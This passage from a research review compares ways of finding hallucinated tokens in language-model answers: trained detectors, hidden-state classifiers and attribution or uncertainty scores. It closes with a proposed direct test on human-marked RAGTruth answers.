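The trained 0.6B detector beat QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times its size and one of the four models that labelled its training data. Increasing the detector's size to 8B added at most 4.6 points but reduced false alarms. On correct MATH-500 solutions, the 0.6B detector flagged about 5% of tokens and the 8B detector flagged 1.3%.

The scores measure agreement with GPT-5 and o3, which may make mistakes. Human raters rated the quality of the mathematical annotations 4.63 out of 5 on average, but Min and colleagues did not have people mark the errors independently.

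Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers on hidden states to distinguish the first token of a hallucinated passage from the tokens that continue it. They used answers from PsiloQA, a dataset with marked hallucinated passages, and from the human-annotated RAGTruth. The table gives the best F1 among five classifiers for each model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the F1 that would result from flagging every token:

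| Model that wrote the answers | First token, best | First token, flag all | Later tokens, best | Later tokens, flag all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B, PsiloQA | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, PsiloQA | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B, RAGTruth | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Flagging every token would score almost as well as the 0.80 reported for TinyLlama, because 57% of the tokens in that test set continued a hallucinated passage. The first tokens of hallucinated passages have lower F1 scores mainly because they are rare. On SmolLM2, the simplest classifier's AUROC was 90% for first tokens and 72% for later ones. Snel and Oh found a similar pattern with entropy, so both hidden states and uncertainty seem to detect the start of a false passage better than the rest of it.

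When the target tokens are rare, a classifier with a high AUROC can still make many mistakes. This one found 39% of the first tokens, and about two thirds of the tokens it flagged were false positives.

Another model's hidden states sometimes worked better than those of the model that wrote the answer. Using Gemma 4 E2B's hidden states on SmolLM2's answers raised the best F1 for first tokens from 0.35 to 0.51. Another model may have learned a fact that the answering model got wrong, so its states could reveal errors made with high confidence. But the evidence is preliminary because Gupta and Buscaldi ran each experiment with only one random seed. Replacing their chosen layers with a random set also raised the simplest classifier's F1 from 0.35 to 0.44, more than half the gain from using Gemma.

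### A direct test of attribution and uncertainty

Wang and colleagues compared attribution scores with GPT-4's marks on TruthfulQA, while Snel and Oh compared uncertainty scores with human marks on RAGTruth. The two studies used different answers, labels and measures, so their results can't show which method finds errors better. A direct test would apply both methods to the same human-marked passages.

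RAGTruth would suit this comparison because it includes answers from open models, whose probabilities and hidden states researchers can recompute. They could train LAFaCT's proxy on part of the data, using only a true-or-false label for each answer. On the remaining false answers, they would rank the tokens separately by DeepLIFT, log-probability and entropy, and take the same number of top tokens from each ranking. If annotators had marked three tokens in a 60-token answer, researchers could count how many of those appear in each method's top three. Choosing three tokens at random would find 0.15 of them on average.

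The test would also need a baseline that simply selects names and numbers, and a separate comparison between the first tokens of false and true names. Results should be reported separately for confident and uncertain errors, because an overall average could hide the cases where attribution could help most. Including signed DeepLIFT scores would show whether LAFaCT's L2 norm discards information that helps to find false words.

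Human marks show where an error is visible, but not necessarily where it began. To test whether a method finds where the error began, researchers could prevent the model from writing the method's top-ranked token, regenerate the rest of the answer, and count how often the new answer is correct. As a control, they would do the same with a random token of the same word type. The human marks and the regeneration test could favour different methods. In Lin and colleagues' GSM8K sample, the marked error and the critical token coincided in 35 of 100 answers, so a method that picks one token per answer could find both in at most 35% of them.
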